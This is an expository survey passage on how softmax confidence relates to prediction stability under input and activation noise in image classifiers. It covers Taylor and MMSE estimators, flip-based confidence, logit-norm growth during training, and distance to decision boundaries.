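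Stability under logit noise of a fixed size depends on the scale of the logits. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each logit gives a stability of 0.921 at a margin of 2 and more than 0.9999 at a margin of 6. *Caliber* (2026), which studies noise added to the scores that a prediction service returns, notes that a ResNet-50 may have margins ten times as large as MobileNetV2's on CIFAR-10, so the same noise affects MobileNetV2 much more. It corrects for this by dividing the noise variance by the square of each model's median margin. Input noise needs no such correction, because scaling up the logits increases the gradient along with the margin.

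### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, the predicted class has $K-1$ competitors. For each competitor $i$, the gap $g_i$ is the predicted class's logit minus the competitor's. Dividing $g_i$ by the norm of its gradient gives, to first order, the distance to the boundary between the two classes. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) defines the geometric margin of a linear classifier as the smallest of these distances.

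The nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the runner-up class. Suppose the logit for "cat" exceeds that for "dog" by 2 and that for "toad" by 3, and the gradients of these differences have norms of 4 and 12. The boundary with "dog" is then 0.5 away and the boundary with "toad" 0.25 away. With noise of σ = 0.25, the logit for "dog" overtakes that for "cat" in 2.3% of trials, and the logit for "toad" does so in 15.9%. Yet "dog" has the higher softmax probability, at 0.11 compared with 0.04 for "toad".

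One cannot simply add these percentages to get the flip rate, because some noise draws cross both boundaries and would count twice. Han and colleagues solve this problem for linear classifiers with the formula

$$S_\sigma=\Phi_R\!\left(\frac{g_1}{\sigma\lVert\nabla g_1\rVert},\dots,\frac{g_{K-1}}{\sigma\lVert\nabla g_{K-1}\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\Phi_R$ is the probability that $K-1$ jointly normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, are all below the listed thresholds. The matrix $R$ contains their correlations. The correlation for two competitors is the cosine of the angle between their gradients.

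Softmax confidence contains no information about the angles between the gradients, which can greatly affect stability. Suppose two competitors both have boundaries half a noise size away, so that each alone would change the prediction in 30.9% of trials. If the gradients point the same way, the boundaries coincide and stability is 0.691. Stability falls to 0.546 if the gradients meet at 60 degrees and to 0.478 if they meet at a right angle. Adding the two percentages and subtracting the sum from 100% gives a stability of 0.383, which is correct only when the boundaries lie on opposite sides of the image.

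For neural networks, Han and colleagues insert the gaps and gradients measured at the image into the same formula. They call the result the Taylor estimator, after the Taylor expansion that approximates a curved function by a straight one. The normal probability still has no closed form, so computing it takes some random sampling. This sampling is done in $K-1$ dimensions instead of one dimension per pixel value, which for CIFAR-10 means 9 dimensions instead of 3,072, and it requires no further runs of the network.

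Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) use a closely related approximation in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They linearise the encoder to turn pixel noise into approximately Gaussian noise on the logits, and they add uncertainty about the last layer's weights. They then sample class probabilities from a distribution fitted to those logits, which speeds up certification by up to 494 times on small devices. The statistical bound computed from these samples covers the sampling error but not, by itself, the error of the linear approximation.

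### What curvature does to the estimate

Very slight curvature can make a linear estimate inaccurate if it occurs in many directions at once. For the image with a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 4, the linear formula gives a stability of 0.977 at σ = 0.25. If the margin also curves downwards along every pixel axis, with a second derivative of −0.0104, the noise in any one pixel value lowers the margin by only 0.0003 on average, but over 3,072 pixel values these reductions add up to about 1. A typical noisy copy then has a margin near 1 instead of 2, and stability is about 0.841.

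Han and colleagues' second estimator corrects for this by replacing the margin and gradient at the clean image with their averages over noisy copies. This gives the straight-line approximation with the smallest mean squared error over the noise, so they call it the minimum mean squared error (MMSE) estimator. In the example, the average margin is 1 and the average gradient is unchanged, so the estimate is 0.841. The estimator settled after about five noisy copies, far fewer than counting flips required. Each copy takes about three times as much computation, because the network also has to run backwards to produce the gradient.

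The two estimators also have error bounds for boundaries with quadratic curvature. The bound for the Taylor estimator grows with the noise size and with the largest curvature relative to the gradient. In the bound for the MMSE estimator, the largest curvature counts only by the amount it exceeds the average curvature. This agrees with the example, where the curvature is the same in every direction and the MMSE estimate is almost exact. With more than two classes, the bounds multiply one term for each boundary, which cannot be right in general because a single flat boundary would make the product zero, however strongly the other boundaries curved.

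The experiments support the estimators more strongly than the bounds do. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the MMSE estimates were closest to the measured stabilities, and the Taylor estimates were nearly as close. Han and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on large gradients, which makes a network closer to linear around each image. For these networks, the estimates stayed accurate up to larger noise sizes.

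Kalita and Singh prove a weaker result that does not assume linearity. A prediction can flip only if the margin is at most √2 times the length of the logit displacement.

### When temperature plays the part of noise size

Han and colleagues also replace the multivariate normal probability with a simpler expression, which they call the multivariate sigmoid:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-t_1}+\dots+e^{-t_{K-1}}}$$

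Each $t_i$ is the threshold $g_i/(\sigma\lVert\nabla g_i\rVert)$. Replacing each $t_i$ with the raw gap $g_i$ gives exactly the softmax confidence. Softmax confidence therefore has the same form as an estimator of stability, except that it doesn't divide each gap by the noise size and the gap's gradient norm.

That omission doesn't matter if all the gradient norms have the same value $k$. Dividing every gap by $\sigma k$ is then the same as dividing every logit by a temperature $T=\sigma k$, so softmax at that temperature equals the simplified estimator. Doubling the noise size doubles this temperature.

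For the simplified estimator to approximate the actual stability, the boundaries should also be orthogonal, meaning that their gradients meet at right angles. This condition arises because the derivation starts from a product of independent probabilities, one per competitor. A symmetrical classifier would not have orthogonal boundaries. If all classes have weight vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the differences between those vectors meet at 60 degrees, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Han and colleagues found that the boundaries in their trained networks were far from orthogonal, but the multivariate sigmoid still followed the normal probability closely on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. This suggests that unequal gradient norms are the more serious obstacle.

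Even with two classes, where the angles don't matter, setting $T=\sigma k$ does not make confidence equal stability. With σ = 0.25 and $k$ = 4, the temperature is 1, and a prediction with a margin of 2 has a confidence of 0.881 but a stability of 0.977. The gap arises because Φ(x) is close to the sigmoid of 1.7x, and the formula omits the 1.7. At other margins the gap can reach 0.12. A temperature of $\sigma k/1.7$ would reduce the largest gap to about 0.01.

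### Testing softmax as an estimator of stability

In 2024, Han and colleagues tested how well softmax confidence estimates stability in practice. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it had larger errors than any of their own estimators. It was close to the measured stability at very small noise sizes, but mainly because both were near 1 for most images.

Confidence could still rank images correctly by stability even if the values matched poorly, so they also computed correlations between the values and between the ranks across images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used MMSE estimates of stability. Confidence and stability were not strongly correlated in ordinarily trained networks. The correlation was higher in networks trained with the gradient penalty, but still mild. The direction of this change fits the formulas, since penalizing large gradients should make the gradient norms more alike. At its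 strongest setting, the penalty also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 85%.

A small convolutional network with 21,878 parameters was trained to tell images with high estimated stability from images with low estimated stability by their pixels. The dataset contained the 25 highest and 25 lowest images in each CIFAR-10 class, 500 in all. On the tenth of the images held out for testing, the network was 92% accurate. When the images were chosen by softmax confidence instead, the accuracy was 58%. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy was 74% for stability and 55% for softmax confidence. Guessing would give 50%.

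This comparison measures how easily a small network can detect each property from the image. Images with high stability tended to be bright, with an object that stood out from its background, while those with low stability had neutral colours and little contrast. A small network can learn such cues from a few hundred examples. Low confidence may instead come from an ambiguous object, which is much harder to recognise. If the researchers had sorted the images by average brightness, the small network would probably have scored close to 100%, but that would not make brightness a good estimator of stability.

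The gap shows that ranking images by confidence and by stability gives different images at the extremes, since identical rankings would have produced identical training sets. The experiment never uses an image's confidence to predict its stability, so the 58% doesn't measure how accurately confidence predicts stability. The figure is also imprecise. A tenth of 500 images is 50, and 29 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 44% to 71%. The correlations are more direct evidence, and they support the more moderate conclusion that, in ordinary networks, confidence only weakly predicts which images are stable.

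Two studies from 2026 suggest that a single pass through a network can nevertheless reveal a good deal about stability. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) took a classifier trained on noisy images and counted its votes on many noisy copies of each training image. They then retrained only its output layers to predict those vote shares from the clean image. Using one clean pass per image instead of up to 10,000 noisy ones, the retrained network came within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy of repeated sampling. The features inside the network therefore contain much of the information about stability, even if the original softmax output does not express it.

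Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, keep the original output but read it from one noisy copy of the input. Their method approves a prediction as robust if the predicted class's score exceeds a threshold. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it approved 56% of images for small changes (a radius of 0.14), compared with 70% for a certificate based on 2,000 noisy passes. For larger changes (a radius of 0.5), the figures were 29% and 55%. This network, too, was trained on images with the same kind of noise, so the result may not carry over to ordinary networks.

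### Inferring confidence from flips

Pitas and Arbel use the relation in the opposite direction. Some commercial classifiers return only the predicted class, without any probability. A user can still send altered copies of an image, count how often the class stays the same and convert that share into a confidence. The gradient norm is unknown, so they replace $\sigma\lVert\nabla g\rVert$ with one constant $a$ for all images:

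$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a\,\Phi^{-1}(S)}}$$

The value of $a$ is chosen using labelled images, 1,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 for ImageNet. This choice ignores the differences in steepness that separate confidence from stability. Tuning on labels also changes what the estimate means, because it pushes the estimate towards the frequency of correct predictions, regardless of the network's softmax output.

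The table shows some of their results for Gaussian noise and random rotations. The baseline assigns 100% confidence to every prediction, so its AUROC is 0.5. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network and dataset | Altered copies | ECE, baseline | ECE, Gaussian | ECE, rotation | AUROC, Gaussian | AUROC, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
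| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.068 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.698 | 0.877 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 0.316 | 0.205 | 0.047 | 0.715 | 0.778 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 0.241 | 0.165 | 0.047 | 0.706 | 0.811 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 2 | 0.147 | 0.143 | 0.128 | 0.518 | 0.608 |

Flips clearly contain information about errors, and flips under rotation contain more than flips under Gaussian noise. With only two copies per image, as on ImageNet, the gains are small. But the baseline is very weak. Pitas and Arbel don't compare their estimates with the softmax confidence that these networks compute internally, so the results don't show how well flips recover that confidence.

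The AUROC figures don't test the formula, because for any positive $a$ it gives the same ranking of images as their flip counts. The altered copies also lowered accuracy, for example from 68.4% to 63.9% with Gaussian noise for the CIFAR-100 ResNet-20. For such cases Pitas and Arbel recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome (lower is better). The score improved from 0.632 to 0.590 with Gaussian noise and to 0.533 with rotations.

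They give two possible reasons for the weaker calibration with Gaussian noise. The noise that reaches the final layer may differ from image to image, so that the same flip rate corresponds to different margins. It may also not follow a normal distribution, which would make Φ the wrong curve. They measured both problems in networks whose internals they could inspect. The explanation is plausible for CIFAR-100, where calibration error across networks and alterations had a correlation of 0.89 with variation between images and 0.94 with departure from the normal curve. It is unsupported for CIFAR-10, where both correlations were negative and not statistically significant. For the CIFAR-10 MobileNet, rotations were worse than Gaussian noise on both measures but still gave better calibration.

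To correct the curve, Pitas and Arbel measured the noise distribution at the final layer on CIFAR-10 and used it in place of Φ on CIFAR-100. Calibration with Gaussian noise improved considerably, but AUROC fell for all three networks.

| Network on CIFAR-100 | ECE with Φ | ECE with measured curve | AUROC with Φ | AUROC with measured curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.165 | 0.010 | 0.706 | 0.538 |
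| ResNet-20 | 0.205 | 0.071 | 0.715 | 0.637 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.169 | 0.053 | 0.747 | 0.647 |

A new curve cannot change the ranking of a given set of flip counts, so the lower AUROC must come from the noise size, which they chose again to suit the new curve. The MobileNet result looks like a case of very faint noise. Its accuracy was almost the same as without noise, and its AUROC was close to chance, as expected if few predictions flipped. Confidence would then be nearly the same for every image, as in Pavlovic's ten-image example.

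The measured curve can also assign less than full confidence to an image whose copies never flipped, which may explain part of the improvement. If none of an image's ten copies flips, the estimated stability is 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite, the original formula then gives a confidence of 1, whatever the value of $a$. The measured curve avoids this because it comes from a finite sample and has no infinite values.

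A later study of medical scans also found that altered copies can improve calibration, although it used the output probabilities and not just the predicted class. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) treated their own CT classifiers as closed systems and gave them 18 altered versions of each scan, including rotated, noisy and blurred ones. Their best method learned from labelled scans how much weight to give each version. It reduced ECE from 0.239 to 0.109 for blood clots in the lungs and from 0.051 to 0.029 for bleeding in the skull. A plain average of all versions reduced ECE to 0.161 in the lung task but raised it slightly, to 0.058, in the skull task.

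The ability to separate scans with the condition from those without it did not improve systematically. In the lung task, one of the learned methods had an AUROC of 0.635, compared with 0.651 for the unaltered scans alone. Le and colleagues conclude that the altered versions mainly adjust the confidence level. This adjustment depends on labelled examples, as does the choice of $a$ in Pitas and Arbel's formula.

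## Average confidence and stability over the course of training

A network's average confidence usually keeps rising after it classifies nearly all its training images correctly. Much of this rise can come from growth in the size of the logits, which doesn't affect stability under input noise. Average confidence can therefore rise for many epochs while average stability stays the same or falls. In the most direct test so far, Ren and colleagues tracked both average confidence and average escape noise through training, and found that confidence rose while escape noise stayed roughly flat. However, they added the noise to the hidden layers, where the scale of the network's internal signals also affects the result.

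### Why cross-entropy keeps raising confidence

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. For an image with label $y$, this loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the labelled class. The loss is zero only if $p_y=1$, which no finite logits can produce. Training can therefore always lower the loss, even on images the network already classifies correctly.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, explain what happens next by splitting the logit vector into a norm $n$ and a direction $u$, so that $z=nu$. The direction alone determines which class wins. The norm determines how strongly softmax favours the winner. The derivative of the loss with respect to the norm is

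$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial n}=-\sum_k p_k\,(u_y-u_k)$$

If the labelled class has the largest logit, none of the differences $u_y-u_k$ is negative, so a larger norm lowers the loss. If another class has the largest logit, a larger norm can raise the loss, and with two classes it always does. Wrong predictions therefore limit the norm's growth early in training. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, a larger norm lowers the loss on all of them.

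For the cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and toad, the prediction is correct if the label is "cat" and wrong if it is "dog".

| Logits | Norm | Confidence | Loss if the label is "cat" | Loss if the label is "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 4.6 | 0.844 | 0.170 | 2.17 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 9.2 | 0.980 | 0.021 | 4.02 |
| 16, 8, 4 | 18.3 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.00 |

Suppose every image in a test set has these logits, and 95% of the images are labelled "cat" and the rest "dog". The average test loss falls from 0.27 in the first row to 0.22 in the second, then rises to 0.40 in the third. The calibration error falls from 0.106 to 0.030, then rises to 0.050, because average confidence starts below the accuracy of 0.95 and ends above it. Test loss and calibration can therefore improve and then get worse even though no prediction changes.

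When the norm grows, confidence rises but stability under input noise does not change, even if the norm grows by a different factor for each image and noisy copy. A change in direction can affect both confidence and stability.

### Evidence from logits, weights and training curves

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) observed this pattern in a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, trained for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10. The average test loss and the test ECE both rose after epoch 150, when they cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) tenfold. The whole increase in loss came from misclassified images, since the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. The softmax probabilities became more concentrated in both groups, so the network grew more confident in its mistakes too.

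They attributed this to growing weights and tested the idea with focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$. This factor weakens the gradient from images the network already classifies confidently. With γ = 3, the gradient is 0.38 times its cross-entropy value at $p_y=0.5$ but only 0.004 times at $p_y=0.9$. At first, the last layer's weights had a smaller norm under cross-entropy than under focal loss. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network became miscalibrated. Stopping at the checkpoint with the lowest validation ECE improved the cross-entropy network's calibration but clearly increased its test error.

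Two years later, Wei and colleagues measured the logits of a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The average logit norm rose over the epochs, even for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Their remedy, logit normalization, divides the logits by their norm and a fixed constant before computing the loss, so the loss depends only on their direction. With the confidence threshold set so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images passed, 50.33% of the house numbers also passed after ordinary training, but only 8.03% did after training with logit normalization. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same, so a network can classify well without its logits growing.

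These studies don't measure how much of the rise in confidence comes from the norm of the logits and how much from their direction. If the logits for an image of a cat change from 4, 2 and 1 to 8, 2 and 1, the norm rises from 4.6 to 8.3, but the direction also changes, and the prediction may become more stable. A plot of logit norms shows that scale could explain rising confidence, but not how much of the rise it explains.

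In *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*, Kallel, Tölle and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with five random seeds. With cross-entropy, confidence levelled off within tens of epochs. Validation loss and ECE reached their best values early and then worsened.

Kallel and colleagues also trained a version that refines its class probabilities over up to 20 steps and is rewarded whenever the log probability of the label increases. Its accuracy rose well before its confidence did, and early in training it was so underconfident that its ECE exceeded 0.6. The two training methods reached comparable accuracy, so how confidence changes over the epochs depends on the training objective. A stability measure may track average confidence under one objective but not another.

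### Calibration, curvature and margins

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* connects these calibration curves to the true margin, which is the labelled class's logit minus the largest other logit. Unlike the ordinary logit margin, the true margin is negative when the prediction is wrong. Once a network with $K$ classes classifies all $n$ training images correctly, its ECE on those images satisfies

$$\frac{Q}{K}\le \mathrm{ECE}\le (K-1)\,Q,\qquad Q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-m_i}$$

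where $m_i$ is the true margin of image $i$. With ten classes and a margin of 5 for every image, $Q$ is 0.0067 and the ECE lies between 0.0007 and 0.061. Doubling all the logits lowers the upper bound to 0.0004. At this stage the accuracy in every bin is 1, so training ECE is simply one minus average confidence. Its decline is the rise in confidence under another name and reveals nothing further about stability.

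If small weight changes have a bounded effect on the logits, $Q$ also limits the sharpness of the loss, which is how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. To test whether ECE and sharpness rise and fall together, the study tracked both in a small network with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with five optimisers (rules that turn gradients into weight updates). The table gives the correlations over the course of training, averaged over four learning rates.

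| Optimiser | ECE on training images | ECE on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM, which seeks flat regions of the loss | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon, which evens out the update across directions | 0.63 | −0.10 |

Each data point behind these correlations is a moment in training. Two curves that both rise and later fall will correlate strongly even if nothing connects them. Here the bounds do connect them for the training images, but on test images the correlation vanished for two of the five optimisers. Whether two averages agree over training may therefore depend on the optimiser and on which images are averaged. Sharpness also concerns changes to the weights, so it doesn't measure stability under pixel noise.

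Under Muon, training ECE fell almost to zero while test ECE stayed high. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* attributes this to fragile margins, which are large at the training images but shrink sharply when the images change slightly. If an image has margin $m$ and the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the margin is at least $m-\varepsilon L$ everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of the image. With $m = 8$, the network's confidence at the image is equally high whether $L$ is 20 or 100, but for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the bound guarantees a margin of at least 6 in the first case and no positive margin in the second.

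The proposed remedy adds two penalties to cross-entropy, one on the squared gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels and the other on changes in the output under adversarial perturbations. In a ResNet-20 trained with Muon on CIFAR-10, the penalties reduced test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.7%. With stochastic gradient descent, the gradient penalty alone reduced ECE from 0.081 to 0.053 and raised accuracy from 75.2% to 80.8%.

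These gains are consistent with the account of fragile margins but don't establish it. Doubling the logits doubles the margin's gradient, so a gradient penalty also keeps the logits small. Smaller logits alone can improve calibration without making any prediction more stable. Separating the two effects would require measuring the margin-to-gradient ratio or the flip rate directly.

### What the theory of growing weights predicts

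Weight growth in linear classifiers has a precise theory. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* cites a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues for training images that a flat boundary can separate. On such images, gradient descent on cross-entropy makes the margins grow without limit, and the direction of the weights converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training images.

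With two classes and a large margin $g$, the loss and the size of its slope are both about $e^{-g}$, so each training step adds less to the margin than the one before. The margin therefore grows like the logarithm of training time, and a margin of 10 takes about 150 times as long to reach as a margin of 5.

To see what this means for stability, write the weights as a length $s$ times a unit vector. An image at distance $d$ from the boundary has a margin of $sd$, which gives

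$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-sd}},\qquad S_\sigma=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

As $s$ grows, confidence approaches 1 for every image that isn't exactly on the boundary. Stability changes only while the boundary is moving. The theory therefore predicts that late in training, confidence keeps rising while stability stays flat. Before that, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training images should approach its maximum, which makes the least stable training predictions more stable. Average stability over all images could still fall, because moving the boundary away from the nearest images can bring it closer to others.

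Weight decay limits this growth by shrinking the weights slightly at every step. For a single training image whose margin equals a single weight, with a common weight decay setting of 0.0005, the margin settles at 5.8 and confidence at 0.997. A real network uses the same weights for many images, so these values don't predict its confidence.

The prediction is weaker for deep networks. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by a factor $a$ multiplies the logits by $a^L$. With 18 layers, weights that are 10% larger make the logits 5.6 times as large. Theorists therefore study normalized margins, which divide the margin by a measure of the size of the weights. One version gives a lower bound on the distance $d$ to the decision boundary:

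$$d\ge\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert W_1\rVert\cdots\lVert W_L\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert W_\ell\rVert$ is the largest factor by which layer $\ell$'s weight matrix can stretch a vector. If the normalized margin grows during training, the guaranteed distance also grows, but the actual distance may be much larger and may even shrink as the guarantee grows. Theory alone therefore can't establish whether average stability in a deep network rises, falls or stays the same.

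### Escape noise over 100 epochs

Ren and colleagues measured average softmax confidence and average escape noise for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at different epochs of a ResNet-18's training. Average confidence rose steadily during training, while average escape noise remained largely stable. Their standard schedule lasts 100 epochs and uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each batch of 256 images. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.01 at epoch 50 and to 0.001 at epoch 80. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, is 0.9, and weight decay is 0.0005.

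The result is one plot for one architecture, with no correlation coefficient. Ren and colleagues don't say whether the 5,000 images came from the training set or the test set. This matters because cross-entropy pushes up the probability of the correct class only on training images. If they are test images, part of the rise in average confidence may come from growing confidence in wrong predictions.

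Such experiments are rare, perhaps because they require so much computation. With 1,000 noisy passes per image, testing 5,000 images at one noise size takes five million passes. Repeating this for 20 noise sizes at 100 checkpoints would take ten billion.

Ren and colleagues conclude that escape noise is not driven by logit scaling but reflects the local geometry of the network's representations, meaning how its hidden layers arrange similar inputs relative to one another. The argument runs as follows:

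1. Scaling up the logits raises confidence without changing any prediction.
2. Average confidence rose during training.
3. Average escape noise did not rise with it.
4. Escape noise therefore reflects something other than logit scale, namely representation geometry.

If the growth happens in the output layer, the claim about logit scale is true by construction. Multiplying that layer's weights and biases by 3 triples every logit in every noisy trial, so each trial's top class stays the same and escape noise cannot change. The experiment is consistent with the claim but isn't needed to establish it, since the claim would hold even if the plot had shown escape noise rising.

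### Where the logits grow

Logits can also grow because the hidden activations feeding the output layer grow. Which layer the growth comes from affects prediction stability under activation noise of a fixed size, but not under input noise, as long as all logits are multiplied by the same factor.

An example network has three classes and a last hidden layer of three ReLU units, one for each class. An image produces activations of 3, 1 and 1 in this layer, and the output layer passes them on unchanged as logits. Gaussian noise enters only at the hidden layer, after the ReLU. The image is √2 activation units from both decision boundaries. With three symmetrical classes, escape noise is about 2.54 times this distance, or 3.6. The table shows the effect of multiplying or dividing the weights and biases of either layer by 3.

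| Change to the network | Activations | Logits | Confidence | Escape noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 0.787 | 3.6 |
| Output layer × 3 | 3, 1, 1 | 9, 3, 3 | 0.995 | 3.6 |
| Hidden layer × 3 | 9, 3, 3 | 9, 3, 3 | 0.995 | 10.8 |
| Hidden layer × 3, output layer ÷ 3 | 9, 3, 3 | 3, 1, 1 | 0.787 | 10.8 |

All four networks predict the same class for every image, with or without noise in the pixels, so they are equally stable under input noise. Tripling the output layer and tripling the hidden layer give identical logits for every image, but one of the resulting networks has three times the escape noise of the other. The last network computes the same function as the original but has three times the escape noise.

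Logit growth can therefore leave activation escape noise unchanged or raise it, depending on which layers grow. The flat curve might mean that only the output layer grew, or that the hidden activations changed scale and another change offset the effect. For example, if the activations went from 3, 1 and 1 to 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, escape noise would stay at 3.6 because it depends on the differences between the activations, but the leading unit would go from three times as active as the others to five times.

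The standard ResNet-18 permits the same kind of rescaling. It uses batch normalization, which brings each channel of a layer to a standard mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. The normalization cancels the effect of larger convolution weights, but the learned scale can still grow. In each of the network's eight residual blocks, tripling the scale and shift just before the middle ReLU and dividing the next convolution's weights by 3 leaves the block's output unchanged for any image. Activation noise added after that ReLU then has only a third of its former effect.

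*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability (2019)* describes a similar effect for weight noise. A plain network built to compute the same function as a residual network has large weights, so the same amount of weight noise changes its output less than that of a plain network with conventional starting weights.

Hidden activity can change a great deal during training even when accuracy hardly does. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) tracked ordinary ten-layer networks through 300 epochs of training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Of 1,000 sampled hidden units, 870 to 880 still responded to differences between images at epoch 30, but only 220 to 250 did at epoch 50 and 67 to 78 at the end. Validation accuracy kept rising over the same epochs, to between 98.3% and 98.5%. Activation noise of a fixed size would have been added to a very different internal signal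 at epoch 100 than at epoch 30.

These networks used a different activation function and a different kind of normalization from ResNet-18, so their numbers don't apply to it. But the results do show that one can't assume hidden activity stays constant during training. If Ren and colleagues had also reported the typical size of the activations at each epoch, readers could tell whether noise with a constant σ disturbed the network equally throughout training.

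### What a flat average leaves open

The flat curve is not enough to show that escape noise reflects representation geometry. Ruling out logit scale would leave several other explanations, including the scale of the activations. Rising confidence also needn't come from logit scale alone. During training, a CIFAR-10 network goes from guessing to classifying most images correctly, so the directions of its logit vectors and its internal representations must change substantially. If average escape noise closely tracked representation geometry, one might expect it to change too. Ren and colleagues' experiments with random labels, which shifted average escape noise, are better evidence for a geometric interpretation.

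An average can also stay flat while most of the values change. Suppose all images start with an escape noise of 0.20. If it then rises to 0.24 for 60% of them and falls to 0.14 for the other 40%, the average is still 0.20. Such a split is plausible because typical images might become more stable as the network learns their class, while the boundary might bend closely around unusual images as the network fits their labels.

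Escape noise is also hard to compare across checkpoints because it measures the stability of the current prediction, which can change during training. If the network confidently and stably classifies a ship as "airplane" at epoch 5 and correctly classifies it as "ship" at epoch 60, the escape noise may be the same at both epochs. Comparing only images whose predicted class stays the same would remove this effect, but it would also exclude many of the images from which the network learned something.

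Flat averages also don't show whether images classified with higher confidence are more stable at a given epoch. The plot by Ren and colleagues could look the same whether the order of the images by confidence matched their order by escape noise exactly at every epoch or was unrelated to it.

### Input noise and distance to the boundary

No published study appears to track the flip rate under random input noise from epoch to epoch. Cohen and Gilmore measured the accuracy of trained networks at nine levels of pixel noise. Repeating such a test at every epoch would measure the loss of accuracy, which isn't the same as the flip rate.

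Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly without noise. Adding noise makes 12 correct predictions wrong and 4 wrong predictions correct, and changes 3 wrong predictions to a different wrong class. Accuracy drops by 8 percentage points, but 19% of the predictions change. If fewer of the network's errors lie near a decision boundary later in training, the lost accuracy and the flip rate could move in opposite directions.

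Other studies track the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated this distance after every epoch with DeepFool. This method treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to the resulting boundary and repeats until the prediction changes. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In the FashionMNIST experiment they describe in most detail, they averaged the distance over 1,000 training images and, separately, over 1,000 test images.

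Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. Their average distance from it jumped after the first epoch and then declined, steeply at first and more gradually later. This distance did not differ significantly between training and test images. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary on average, and their distance also fell as training continued.

Mickisch and colleagues considered two explanations for the decline and found evidence against both. Overfitting doesn't explain it well, because the distance to the decision boundary fell even while test error was falling. The networks also had the capacity for a more distant boundary, since the same architectures largely avoided the decline when trained on adversarial examples.

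The decline in estimated distance is also hard to explain as a measurement error caused by rising confidence. Mickisch and colleagues describe DeepFool as linearising the class probabilities instead of the logits. In a two-class linear classifier with margin $g$, this version gives an estimate $\sinh(g)/g$ times the true distance, which is 1.8 times at a margin of 2 and 34 times at a margin of 6. Growing logits would therefore make the estimated distance rise. If margins grew during these epochs, as they normally do under cross-entropy training, the gradient norms must have grown even faster for the distance to fall.

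*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning (2021)* reports a somewhat different curve for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The average distance from the test images to the boundary fell rapidly during the first few epochs, then fluctuated for many epochs without falling further. The later part resembles Ren and colleagues' flat escape noise, although their measure concerns random noise in the hidden layers rather than distance to the nearest boundary in pixel space. A shorter distance to the nearest boundary also doesn't necessarily mean that random noise will flip more predictions.

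Robustness to adversarial attacks can rise much later in training. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) attacked their networks throughout training with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels to raise the loss. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the attacked images began to rise after about 10,000 steps and had nearly reached the accuracy on clean images by 200,000 steps. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness.

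They explain it by how ReLU networks divide the space of possible images into regions and behave linearly within each one. The number of region borders near the data fell, rose and fell again during training. During the second fall, the borders moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary, so the network became smoother around each image. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness (2026)* shows the same association in a fully connected network with residual connections on MNIST, where adversarial accuracy rose as the number of borders near the data fell.

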